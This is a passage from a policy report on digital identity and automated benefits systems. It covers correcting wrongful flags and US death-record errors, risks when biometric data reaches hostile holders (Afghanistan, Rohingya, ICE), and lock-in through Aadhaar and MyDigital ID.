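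The model keeps what it has learned after the deployer clears one family's flag, so the deployer also has to correct the training records, retrain the model and score everyone again. It can find the people the old version wrongly flagged only if it has kept that version and the data used for each score.

The worst harm in the Dutch scandal came from the repayment rule, which would have ruined families who had made small mistakes even if the model had selected families perfectly fairly. Deployers should therefore test what happens after someone is flagged as carefully as they test the software that flags them.

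### Living people in US death records

A database entry can spread in the same way without any score or model. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration (SSA) added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records, according to a letter from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025). The Department of Homeland Security had asked for this to press them to leave the country.

In a disclosure published by US senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026), Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior official at the agency, says someone entered 8 March 2025 as the date of death for all the immigrants. He says the system copied the entries overnight to the Death Master File, which banks, employers and other agencies use to check whether people are alive. Latin Times' *6,300 Latino Immigrants Listed as ‘Dead’ by Trump Administration* (2025) reports that nothing in the file distinguished the immigrants from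 people who had died.

Relying parties usually act on a death entry without checking it. Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) of the *Washington Post* report that when living people are listed in the file, banks close their accounts and their public health insurance stops. Many also lose their credit history, so they fail checks by landlords, employers and utility companies. A relying party may even suspect a living person of stealing a dead person's identity.

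Dozens of the listed immigrants found they were locked out in this way and went to Social Security offices, which reinstated them. The SSA removed the false death entries for the whole group in early June, about two months after making them. Later that month it put a new marker on the same records, which gave banks another reason to turn these people away. The system that banks use to check Social Security numbers then showed about 6,300 people as "unverified", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*.

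People whom the SSA mistakenly lists as dead face similar trouble. It made 12,504 such errors in 2025, or 0.22 per cent of the deaths it recorded, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). After correcting its own file, the agency gives each person a letter, which they must show to banks and others themselves. The Baltimore Banner reported on a lawsuit by a woman named Evans, who had received her letter in January. According to the suit, her bank still closed her account, she lost her water supply because the bill went unpaid, and another federal agency kept insisting that she was dead.

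Corrections also spread less reliably than the original entries. According to an older audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, subscribers paid extra for monthly updates with corrections and deletions. Some buyers had put the file online for anyone to read.

The Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019) reports that the SSA obtains proof of only some deaths because it collects death reports to run its own benefits. A report may be good enough to stop a pension that the agency can restart, but not to close someone's bank account. The file is still worth having because it helps prevent more than $50 million in improper payments a month, according to a letter from Senator Hirono's office.

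### 100,000 flags, 5,000 of them wrong

Suppose the benefits ID software flags 100,000 people who each receive 100 dollars a week, and 5 per cent of the flags are wrong. The ministry stops all their payments at once. Assume that in each month without payments, 5 per cent of the wrongly flagged households that have so far avoided lasting harm suffer it, through an eviction, a ruinous debt or an untreated illness.

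| | Ministry corrects errors after two weeks | Ministry corrects errors after one year |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Payments they miss | $1 million | $26 million |
| Households with lasting harm | about 117 | about 2,300 |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but the slower correction harms about 20 times as many households. If corrections take a year, the ministry would have to cut the share of wrong flags from 5 per cent to about 0.25 per cent to harm as few households as with the faster correction. Halving the time it takes to answer appeals may be much easier.

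The 5 per cent monthly rate is invented, and a real ministry should measure its own. The true rate probably starts lower, while people still have savings, and then rises, which would make early correction even more valuable.

### Design choices and their costs

Notice before action lets people point out an error while it is still easy to fix. The notice has to explain what the ministry believes and why. FOX 17 reported that a 2016 audit found Michigan's agency needed to explain its accusations better. The ministry also shouldn't treat a failure to reply as an admission. Some people who were sent Robodebt letters could not answer because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In the example, paying everyone during two weeks' notice would cost up to 19 million dollars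 in payments to the 95,000 people the software had flagged correctly.

Continuing to pay during an appeal protects people when the first check misses an error in their case. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that officials not collect a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly lets them. If 9,500 of the correctly flagged people also appealed, each week of delay would cost the ministry 950,000 dollars. That expense gives the ministry a reason to decide appeals quickly, whereas stopping payments makes the claimant bear the cost of delay.

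Human review helps only if the reviewer has the evidence, the time and the power to overturn the flag. At half an hour each, 100,000 reviews would take 50,000 hours and cost 1 million dollars at 20 dollars an hour. Dutch officials often skipped review. In the cases PwC studied, 70 per cent of the decisions that someone was not entitled to a benefit had not been checked by a colleague. A ministry can test its reviewers by mixing in flags it knows to be wrong. If they catch 90 per cent of these, they will probably miss about 500 of the 5,000 real errors. When several people win appeals for the same reason, the ministry should suspend the rule and recheck everyone it affected.

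Flags should expire, perhaps after a year, unless someone adds new evidence. Staff will then have to reopen some genuine cases, and a few repeat offenders will get a clean record. Markers that protect people, however, should not expire automatically. Australia's welfare agency marked some people as vulnerable so that Robodebt would exclude them or give them extra help, but the markers often lapsed. The Royal Commission recommended that staff speak to the person before removing a marker.

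The ministry should also record every recipient of a flag, send each correction to all of them and ask for confirmation. Suppose it shares each wrong flag with four agencies, and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing the correction. About 1,720 of the 5,000 people will then still be flagged by at least one agency. If reminders cut the chance to 1 per cent, the number falls to about 197. The record of recipients needs protecting, and recipients should be required to reverse any action they took because of the flag, since updating a file does not reopen a bank account. Sharing only flags that a caseworker has confirmed would avoid much of this work.

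A weekly limit on decisions keeps errors from accumulating faster than staff can correct them. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each year, according to extracts from the commission's report on the site of Self-Employed Australia. Robodebt claimed money from an average of about 100,000 people a year. In the example, 100 caseworkers who each review 60 flags a week need 17 weeks to review them all. If the ministry acts only on flags they have reviewed, the average person waits about eight weeks, and the ministry pays about 75 million dollars to people who should not receive it. With 300 caseworkers, the review would take the same 50,000 hours of work, but those payments would fall to about 22 million dollars, so a shortage of reviewers can cost far more than their wages.

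A limit also gives staff time to check a sample before acting on the rest. If Michigan officials had checked 200 of the computer's fraud findings by hand at the start, they would have found about 186 mistakes at an error rate of 93 per cent. Schofield alleges that Homeland Security later sent the SSA a list of 2.7 million more people to mark as dead. A colleague looked up 25 of them at random, and none were dead. From that sample alone, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 11 per cent of the people on the list had died. Schofield and his team refused to make the entries, and the plan has not gone ahead, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026).

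### Whether paying first lets fraud through

Paying first can also be irreversible, because a government can rarely recover money from an impostor who used a stolen name. Michigan paid 39 billion dollars in unemployment benefits to 3.5 million people during the pandemic, and auditors found that at least 3.9 billion of it was improper and mostly beyond recovery, Bridge Michigan reported. Lawmakers from both parties had urged the agency to pay quickly, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). A Deloitte report later put the loss to fraud at up to 8.5 billion dollars, almost all of it federal money, according to the Detroit Free Press.

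But Michigan also failed people by holding money back. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. Many of those claims were probably fraudulent, but any honest claimants were still waiting for their money.

A deployer can treat new and existing claimants differently. It can hold the first payment on a new claim until it confirms the applicant's identity, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks and an emergency payment for anyone who proves her identity in person. It can keep paying a claimant it has known for years, because it can deduct any overpayment from her later benefits at a rate she can afford. A government can presumably recover money that known claimants owe, since Australia collected 751 million dollars from people who did not lawfully owe it.

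The cost of paying first depends on how often the flags are wrong. This table shows how much goes to people who are not entitled for every dollar that goes to people who are.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Dollars paid to people who are not entitled |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.00 |
| 47.5%, as in Michigan's 2017 review | 1.11 |
| 93%, as in Michigan's 2016 review | 0.08 |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, paying first looks expensive. Two weeks of payments to the 95,000 people whom the software flagged correctly would cost 19 million dollars if the ministry recovered none of it. If caseworkers catch every error in those two weeks, paying first would spare about 2,300 households lasting harm compared with stopping payments and taking a year to correct errors, at about 8,300 dollars per household. If the ministry really could stop payments and correct every error within two weeks, paying first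 would spare only about 117 households, at about 163,000 dollars each. Stopping first might then be defensible for people with savings or other income.

Few ministries can safely assume they correct errors fast enough to justify stopping payments first. Robodebt's victims waited years for refunds, and Michigan needed two years just to review its old cases. A ministry that wants to stop payments first and correct errors later should have to show, from its own records, how long its last thousand corrections took.

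## Planning for a change in who holds the data

A ministry that corrects its errors quickly protects people only while it runs the system. The benefits ID will hold data on 18-year-olds who may live another 60 years. If elections continue every four years, 15 parliaments could change the rules in that time. Strong passwords, regular audits and honest staff are good evidence of how the present holder will treat the data, but the next holder will control the passwords, appoint the auditors and hire the staff.

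Capture and compelled transfer are two of the four ways data can reach a new holder or a new use. In a capture, an army or a faction seizes the system. In a compelled transfer, the deployer still exists but a government makes it hand over records. A charity that needs the host country's permission to work there can be compelled without a court order.

Data can also change hands in a sale or insolvency. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, its assets for sale included customers' DNA data, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business for $305 million. Finally, a government can lawfully change the purpose of data it already holds by passing a new law or reinterpreting an existing one.

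Relying on a contractor makes all this harder to control. Kimery's *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (2026) reports that the World Food Programme was preparing to renew its contract with the data-analysis company Palantir in August 2026 without a settled exit strategy, although a UN audit had raised privacy concerns.

### What the Taliban took over in Afghanistan

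Foreign governments and international bodies paid for biometric systems in Afghanistan for years before the Taliban took the country in August 2021. *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published by Human Rights Watch in March 2022, examined six of these systems. It drew on interviews with 12 Afghans who knew the systems well, six of them judges, and with UN staff, US officers and foreign researchers.

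| System | What it held | Did the Taliban get it? |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card | Irises, fingerprints and photo; relatives' names, ethnicity, tribe, religion and profession | Probably, since they took over the ministry that ran it |
| Army and police payroll | Home, relatives, ethnicity, religion and two character witnesses; biometrics from early 2021 | Disputed |
| Army and police biometric register | Irises, fingerprints and photos | Unknown |
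| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, families, addresses and cars | The judges think so, but it is unconfirmed |
| Intelligence agency payroll | Similar details about its staff | One unnamed former official said so, but it is unconfirmed |
| US military database | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including workers on US-funded projects | Reportedly some handheld scanners with local copies |

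The dispute over the army and police payroll shows how little outsiders can learn after a collapse. A former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban did not. Technical staff had told him that they lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country. The US government did not give a substantive answer.

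Each captured scanner could hold several thousand profiles, with details such as which US agency a person worked for. A US special forces veteran doubted the Taliban could read the devices without help, but thought Pakistan might help them, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy could be life or death in Afghanistan*.

A former military commander said that the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his irises and fingerprints with a US-made device, and told him they would kill him if the scan confirmed he was military. The device found no match, and they let him go.

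The evidence of successful matches is weaker. Judges showed researchers a message from a Telegram group about a colleague in Bamiyan whom the Taliban arrested at a passport office. Members of the group said that his fingerprints had identified him, so the account is at least third-hand. Another judge said that Taliban members looked for her at her mother's home, and that only the Supreme Court system linked her to that address. This suggests that they used the system, but neighbours could also have told them.

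Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between August and October 2021, but did not show that a database led the killers to any of them. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* is similarly cautious about the evidence. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters had scanned bus passengers and executed those they identified as security forces, but Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that nobody established where the fighters got their data.

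There is good evidence of the attempted searches, and the Taliban probably have at least some of the data. No one has proved that the data led to any deaths, but this should not reassure a deployer much, because the people best placed to prove it are dead, in hiding or working for the Taliban.

Many Afghans foresaw the danger. Five of the judges hid their occupation when they applied for the national identity card, and a former deputy commander registered as a farmer. The question about profession therefore endangered applicants who answered honestly and led others to put false answers in the register.

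The payroll systems had a better justification. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes them as tools for reducing fraud and corruption that became tools for persecution. But from 2007 the police had managed with a payroll system, built by the UN Development Programme, that held names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics. Biometrics were added to the new payroll system in early 2021, about six months before the Taliban took power.

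### The registration of Rohingya refugees

In Bangladesh, refugees' data was shared by agreement rather than seized. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority to whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship, and hundreds of thousands of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017. In January 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, signed a data-sharing agreement with the Bangladeshi government. That June the agency and the government began jointly registering the refugees, recording their fingerprints, iris scans, photographs, family details and places of origin. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other aid.

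Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar reportedly approved about 42,000, or 5 per cent. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) says UNHCR acknowledged that the data on the lists from 2019 onwards, including non-digital thumbprint images, came from the joint registration. UNHCR said it played no part in drawing up the lists.

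The two organisations disagree about consent. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 of them said nobody had asked whether their data could go to Myanmar. One of the 23 noticed after leaving the registration centre that his receipt had "yes" ticked beside that question. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The remaining man said staff did ask him, but he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card.

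UNHCR replied that staff asked every family a separate, explicit question about Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice before anyone signed, and counselled families in their own languages. It said families who refused received the same aid as everyone else. It told Human Rights Watch that it had found no harm to refugees from the sharing, but conceded that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

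The interviews can't show how common the problem was, because Myanmar had cleared for return 21 of the 24 people interviewed, compared with 5 per cent of everyone on the lists. But UNHCR could have strengthened its case by publishing the number of families who refused, and it did not. Its staff also told the public in 2018 that the registration had no link to repatriation, and they acknowledged that they had not carried out the full data protection impact assessment that the agency's policy required.

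All 21 people hid in other camps when they learned that Myanmar had cleared them to return. By June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back, but people had been frightened into hiding and faced a lasting risk because Myanmar keeps the data. The Myanmar military had taken power in a coup that February. If a refugee had freely agreed in 2018 to share her details with the previous government, the military government now had them, and she could not withdraw them. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Zara Rahman, a researcher who had warned of this outcome in 2017, wrote that shared biometric data is virtually impossible to get rid of.

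### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Since 2025, US agencies have repurposed data that people supplied to drive, vote, pay tax or get medical care. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) searches much of it through ImmigrationOS, a Palantir system that combines licence-plate, utility and biometric records, according to CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement*. A 2022 study that CSIS cites found that ICE had already scanned the driving-licence photos of one adult in three.

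The linking continued through 2026. ICE had deployed 12 AI applications by October and was building a common data layer across its enforcement systems, according to Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026). It was also planning to spend more than 100 million dollars on a network of analysts to handle biometric and biographic queries (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations*). The agency's records show that it has analysed voter data on a large scale and plans to move the results into ELITE, another Palantir enforcement system (Kimery, 2026, *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*).

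Agents can now run these checks in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of a face with hundreds of millions of records. A coalition of advocacy groups says agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, the government keeps the data for 15 years, and ICE officials have treated a match as conclusive even when a birth certificate contradicted it (Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*). These groups oppose the programme, and the department has not released a policy for the app that outsiders could use to check their claims.

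The government has a legal basis for part of this. Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security in 2004 to verify foreign nationals biometrically when they enter and leave the country. For wider uses, ICE relies on Executive Order 14161, signed by President Trump in January 2025, which calls for vetting "to the maximum degree possible". The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency adopts new technology that collects personal information. CSIS finds that ICE has treated the order as a reason to set these assessments aside. Although an executive order cannot repeal a statute, an agency can ignore the statute until a court or Congress stops it.

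Court challenges have had mixed results. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington found that the tax agency had unlawfully given ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and suspended the sharing. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to block the same arrangement in a separate case. A judge in San Francisco ruled in December 2025 that ICE could use basic details such as addresses from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, but not medical records from the states that had sued. All three rulings were interim. A lawsuit in Maine alleges that officials used Mobile Fortify and other tools to intimidate people who filmed arrests.

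Even supporters of stricter immigration enforcement have reason to worry about how easily the purpose changed. Officials used the death records to press immigrants to leave, and a later administration could use the tools just as effectively against different targets. Pooling the data also makes a breach more damaging, because a foreign intelligence service can get from one system what it once had to steal from many.

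### The hostile-holder test

RAND, a US research institute, warns that biometrics and digital ID bought for security can become tools for targeting people. It recommends that security agencies have to justify their need for such technology before they acquire it, according to Kimery's *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting* (2026). A deployer can apply the same rule to each item of data by asking two questions:

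1. What could a hostile holder do with this field in one day?
2. Would the service still work without it?

The one-day limit keeps attention on harms that would happen before anyone could flee, go to court or wipe a server. It also makes the deployer consider how much of what a new owner would need is already in place. *Pillars of Identity Intelligence* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that using identity data for intelligence requires a reliable and unchangeable identifier, a good way to retrieve records, and a competent bureaucracy. A biometric register with a search screen supplies the first two. The Taliban tried to fill the remaining gap by detaining two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the Afghan systems, but the company refused to keep it running for them.

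The test is urgent in Myanmar, where the government is building a national digital identity system during a civil war. The plan runs to 2030 and includes biometrics, smart cards and mobile ID. *Myanmar's digital ID strategy comes amid a fraught landscape* (Liang, 2026) reports that the system will give people unique numbers and absorb the existing national registration cards. A foreign lender or vendor considering whether to help could begin with a table like this, in which most of the fields come from the Afghan systems.

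| Field | What a hostile holder could do in a day | Would an ID service work without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, religion | Print a list of a whole minority | Yes |
| Profession | List every judge, soldier and journalist | Yes |
| Relatives and witnesses | Find someone to threaten when the person has fled | Mostly; parents' names can help to tell people apart |
| Home address | Send police to the door | Usually; a district and a way to make contact are enough |
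| Central face images | Name the people in photographs of a protest | Yes, if the image stays on the card |
| Central fingerprints or irises | Identify a prisoner who gives a false name | Yes, unless the service must stop double registration |
| Log of where people used the ID | Find out who visited which clinic or lawyer | Yes, once any disputes are over |
| Name, date of birth, number | Look up someone already under suspicion | No |

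Officials can sometimes infer information that was left out of a database from what remains. Privacy International notes that they could easily work out an Afghan's ethnicity from his mother tongue and the names of his father and grandfather. Suppose a country of 50 million has a minority of 1 million, and software can guess from names whether someone belongs to it, with 90 per cent accuracy for members and non-members alike. It would flag 900,000 members and 4.9 million other people, so 84 per cent of those flagged would not belong to the minority. That list would be much less useful to a persecutor than a record of each person's ethnicity, although a ruthless government might act on it anyway.

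Adding addresses to the search would remove most of this protection. If 900,000 of the minority live in a few districts alongside 1.1 million others, a search limited to those districts would flag 810,000 members and 110,000 others, so 88 per cent of the people flagged would be members. The deployer therefore needs to test fields in combination as well as one at a time.

In Myanmar, the test can be applied without guessing who might take over, because the government has already pressed Rohingya to accept cards that identify them as non-citizens. The war adds the risk that another armed group could capture any registration office. A foreign lender should at least refuse to pay for fields that record ethnicity or religion, or for a central biometric store. It should settle this before signing, because it will have little influence afterwards. Myanmar might find the money elsewhere, but the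 lender would still have avoided building the register itself and could fund birth registration, which needs far less data.

### Which safeguards a later government could reverse

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Can a later government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | All four kinds of change | Only by collecting the data again |
| Holding data in separate places | Capture of one site, or sale of one company | Yes, by ordering the holders to connect their files |
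| Destroying keys in an emergency | Sudden capture | Not for the destroyed data, but it can collect again |
| Legal limits | Sale, compelled transfer, change of purpose | Yes, by repealing, reinterpreting or ignoring them |

Collecting less data is the most durable of these measures. A new government could order everyone to give the missing fingerprints, but for the benefits ID that would take 200 working days and would be hard to hide. People would have time to object, stay away or leave. The government could not fully reconstruct some other data, such as a log of which clinics people visited five years ago. The drawback is that the present ministry also has to do without the data, and will catch fewer duplicate registrations.

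Storing data separately limits the damage if a local office changes hands, but does little if the national government does. Regional offices in Afghanistan could look up only people registered in their own region, but authorised staff in Kabul could look up anyone. In the United States, separate agencies held tax, health and licence records for decades, until officials decided to link them. Dividing protected templates among several computers has the same weakness if one government can give orders to everyone who runs them. Keeping a share abroad helps, but it exposes people to a foreign government and could leave the ministry unable to pay benefits if relations break down.

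To prepare to destroy its data in an emergency, a ministry can encrypt the database and split the key into, say, five pieces, any three of which can unlock it. Five officials in different places hold one piece each. If three of them destroy their pieces, nobody can read the data again. Destroying the pieces takes minutes, whereas wiping servers and backups can take days.

It works only if the officials recognise the emergency in time and no readable copies exist elsewhere. Scanners in the field can hold such copies. The Pentagon's inspector general found that some US military biometric devices did not encrypt their data and that nobody had certified the data's destruction, and Congress later ordered the department to fix both problems (Biometric Update's *Biometrics in warfare surveillance raise new oversight challenges*). The new holder may also seize the officials before they act.

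Destroying the keys is irreversible. If three officials did it because of a false rumour of a coup, the ministry would have to enrol 10 million people again. It should keep a simple list of names and payments, encrypted with a different key, so that nobody goes hungry in the meantime. The method is also unsuitable for a lawful change of government. Officials who destroyed a public register because they disliked an election result would probably be committing a crime, and few people would want them to have that power.

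Legal limits protect data best when a company or charity holds it. A contract can require deletion if the company fails, and a statute can stop a buyer from using the data for anything new. These limits are weaker against the state that makes the law, and useless against an army. Internal policies are weaker than legal limits, as UNHCR's were in Bangladesh. Human Rights Watch recommends that UNHCR keep registration for aid entirely separate from registration for return, let people withdraw consent, and put impact assessments under independent supervision. A legislature can also make the authority to keep a biometric store expire every five years, so that a later government has to win a public vote to keep the store and can't just leave the old law in place.

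These safeguards work best together. The deployer should repeat the test whenever the situation changes, including before a new data-sharing agreement or a merger. Global Partners Digital (2026) similarly designed its human rights framework for use from the first assessment of a public digital system through to its decommissioning.

### When registration protects people

A deployer that thinks only about hostile data holders may decide to register nobody, which can be just as dangerous. A government that wants to expel a minority benefits if its members have no papers. Myanmar cancelled the temporary registration cards of many Rohingya in 2015, and most of those who reached Bangladesh had no official proof of where they came from. UNHCR argued that recording their former homes helped to preserve their right to return. It also persuaded Bangladesh to print on the refugees' Smart Cards a commitment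 that the cardholder should not be forced back to Myanmar.

*The Double Edge Sword of Humanitarian Technologies* (Su and Thayaalan, 2023) describes Rohingya refugees who distrusted UNHCR's biometric system but also feared the erasure of their identity. Elsewhere, too, some people lose services because they lack a digital ID, while others avoid enrolling because states such as Sudan and Ethiopia have targeted people by ethnic group, or by surnames and addresses that suggest it, according to the South African technology site Stuff.

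A signed copy of her registration and a tamper-evident log would let a refugee prove she was registered even if a government deleted its own record, so much of this protection does not require a central biometric store.

Withholding sensitive details is harder when a person needs them to claim a right. To show that she may return to a particular village, a Rohingya woman has to reveal her name, her family and the village to the government that drove her out. UNHCR could have recorded those details in 2018, while memories were fresh and relatives were alive to confirm them, and kept them from both Bangladesh and Myanmar until she decided to go back. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that the country of origin should receive personal data only after the person has confirmed that she wants to return. Myanmar would have to check each claim later, so some families would wait longer to go home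 once it was safe. But the fingerprints of refugees who had not chosen to return would not have gone to the government they had fled.

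## Keeping alternatives open and closing a system down

When a benefits ID launches, a minister could stop it with a single order, because offices still accept paper and clerks still know how to check it. Five years later, with that paper process gone, the same order would leave millions of people unpaid, even though nobody decided to make the system permanent.

Ordinary savings are enough to remove the alternatives to an ID system. A bank that trusts the ID closes the counter where staff used to inspect birth certificates. The ministry sees that only 3 per cent of claimants still use paper and stops printing the forms. Clerks who could spot a forged certificate retire, and nobody trains their replacements to do it. Lawyers drafting a bill on school meals include the ID number because every child has one, and the next vendor contract is based on the present matcher. All of this makes revoking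 the ID more disruptive, even for people who never wanted it.

### Path dependence and its critics

Economists call a process path-dependent when early events, even accidental ones, shape where it ends up. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an early lead can grow until a better rival cannot catch up. In 1985, Paul David gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had outlasted better layouts because typists had already learned it.

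Suppose each of the 200 relying parties gets 10,000 dollars a year from the present system, plus 100 dollars for every other party that uses it, because they can exchange records. A rival system is worth 15,000 dollars a year plus the same 100 dollars per other user. Each party gets 29,900 dollars while everyone uses the present system, and would get 34,900 if they all moved. But a party that moved alone would get only 15,000, so nobody goes first. A party gains by moving only after at least 75 others have moved.

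Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence against QWERTY was poor. Some of it came from tests involving the inventor of the rival keyboard, and a US government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. In later work they separated three situations that people call lock-in. A lasting choice may be as good as any other, it may look bad now but have been reasonable given what people knew then, or people may have kept an inferior option when they knew of a better one and could have switched to it. They expected the third to be rare, because somebody can usually profit by organising the switch, so a system that lasts may simply be a good one. In the example, a vendor could compensate the first 75 parties for about 560,000 dollars, while the switch would gain all 200 a total of 1 million dollars a year.

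That is a fair warning against treating all dependence as failure, but it is weaker for identity systems because it relies on rivals being free to compete. If the law names one ID, no vendor can pay offices to leave it, and its survival is little evidence of its quality. The best evidence that people prefer an ID is that they keep using it when they have a decent alternative.

### India's Aadhaar check for cooking gas

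In October 2023, India's petroleum ministry told oil companies to run biometric Aadhaar checks on people who received cooking gas subsidies, according to India Education Diary's *MoPNG issues clarification on Biometric Aadhaar Authentication of LPG Consumers*. In July 2024 the ministry stated that nobody had lost a service or benefit for not completing the check. *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* (2026), a critical account in the Indian consumer magazine Moneylife, reports that some distributors were still threatening to disconnect customers, including people who had never received a subsidy. Distributors also turned away elderly people and labourers whose worn fingerprints failed the scan.

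Then war in West Asia disrupted gas supplies. In March 2026 the ministry announced that all household customers had to authenticate, and NDTV reported that those who did not might have their refills disrupted. The ministry soon clarified that the supply of refills "is not affected in any case", according to News On AIR's *Govt Clarifies LPG Biometric Aadhaar Authentication Required Only for Unauthenticated Customers* (2026). In August the oil companies set a deadline, then extended it by a week to ease long queues, according to The Hitavada's *Final call for LPG e-KYC; Deadline ends today*.

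Since 1 October 2026, only households that have completed the check can buy gas at the regulated price. According to Prokerala's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026), the government wants to get subsidised gas to eligible households, remove duplicate connections and stop traders from diverting household cylinders to businesses. State-owned oil companies were also losing more and more money on the sales. People who refuse the check can still buy 5 or 10 kg cylinders at the market price if the local distributor has them.

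The government put the subsidy at about 210 rupees on a standard 14.2 kg cylinder, so a household that uses eight cylinders a year would pay about 1,700 rupees more a year if it refused to authenticate. By 19 September, 274 million customers had authenticated, almost 90 per cent of the total. That left about 30 million, or roughly 1,200 for each of India's 25,600 distributors.

The case for the check is substantial. Even Moneylife accepts that diversion was a real problem during the shortage, and Muralidharan's team found compelling evidence that an earlier Aadhaar-linked gas scheme reduced fraud. But officials have overstated the savings before. India's national auditor found that 92 per cent of the 233 billion rupees the government claimed to have saved in 2015–16 came from cheaper oil. The ministry was also extending one-time delivery codes, which need no biometrics, from 50 to 90 per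 cent of customers. These codes make it hard to log a cylinder as delivered when it went elsewhere, but they would not identify a household with two connections.

The legal basis is less clear. Moneylife explains that in 2018 the Supreme Court let the government require Aadhaar for benefits paid from public funds, but not for services outside welfare schemes, so customers who paid the full price did not have to authenticate. The September statement describes an "implicit subsidy" on household cylinders, which the oil companies bear. If that counts as a publicly funded benefit, the government can require authentication from nearly every household that cooks with gas. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains.

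### Malaysia's MyDigital ID

Malaysia launched MyDigital ID, a single login for online services, in late 2023. The road transport department soon announced that drivers would need it from October 2024 to use its app, MyJPJ, which shows their licences and road tax. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy minister who supported digital ID, called this "a really bad idea" because nobody had tested the system under heavy use. The government withdrew the requirement, according to Biometric Update's *Malaysia backtracks on national digital ID requirement for transport dept app*. By then the announcement had helped raise registrations from 465,000 in July to 700,000 in mid-September.

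The requirement came back the next year. By July 2025, MyDigital ID was connected to 82 systems, 35 of them fully operational government platforms, according to The Exchange Asia's *MyDigital ID To Soon Be The Only Way To Log In*. In August the government announced that passwords would stop working for MyJPJ and the police app for paying traffic fines, according to Business Today's *MyDigital ID To Become Mandatory For Key Govt Services* (2025). The transport department set the date for February 2026, then postponed it to March and again to May, according to Paul Tan's Automotive News' *MyDigital ID will be sole MyJPJ login effective May 1* (2026).

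The department's head said a single verified login would improve security, leave people with fewer passwords and make services more efficient. Bernama's *MyJPJ To Adopt MyDigital ID As Sole Login Method Starting May 1* (2026) adds that the app had more than 14 million users. A guest mode gives limited access without a login, and permanent residents can still use the old login through other channels.

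By October 2026, 14.2 million people had registered for MyDigital ID, about 18 times as many as two years earlier, according to The Star's *MyDigital ID hits 14.2 million registrations with over 82 million logins* (2026). The increase doesn't measure how many of them like the system, because millions of drivers lost the old login during that period. Connecting systems also lets mistakes in one affect others. SoyaCincau's *New MyKad hits another snag* (2026) reported that in September, people with Malaysia's redesigned identity card could not register for MyDigital ID online.

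More uses may follow. *MyDigital ID Key to Enforcing 16-Year-Old Social Media Age Limit* (Abdul Rahim, 2026) reports that a consumer group wants MyDigital ID to enforce a minimum age for social media. The finance ministry is testing the ID as an extra identity check at banks to reduce impersonation. A senator proposed making it mandatory at banks because of AI-driven scams, but the ministry is not yet considering that, according to *MyDigital ID financial integration under way, says ministry* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* (Liang, 2026) describes the ID as becoming essential to more services. It could become something few people can manage without, even if parliament never votes to require it.

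### Measuring whether exit is still possible

A deployer can watch for this by measuring how hard it would be to leave, starting before launch and repeating the measurements every year.

| Measure | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of services with a working alternative | Send testers without the ID to randomly chosen offices | Staff turn them away or tell them to come back |
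| Extra cost of refusing the ID | Compare price, waiting time and travel | Poor people can't afford to refuse |
| Time needed to switch vendor | Ask a second supplier to load a set of exported test records | It exceeds the notice period in the contract |
| Staff who can run the older method | Count those who have done so in the past year | Whole districts have nobody |
| Laws and contracts that name the ID | Keep a public list | The list grows and nothing on it has an end date |
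| Time needed to pay everyone without the ID | Rehearse it | People would run out of money first |

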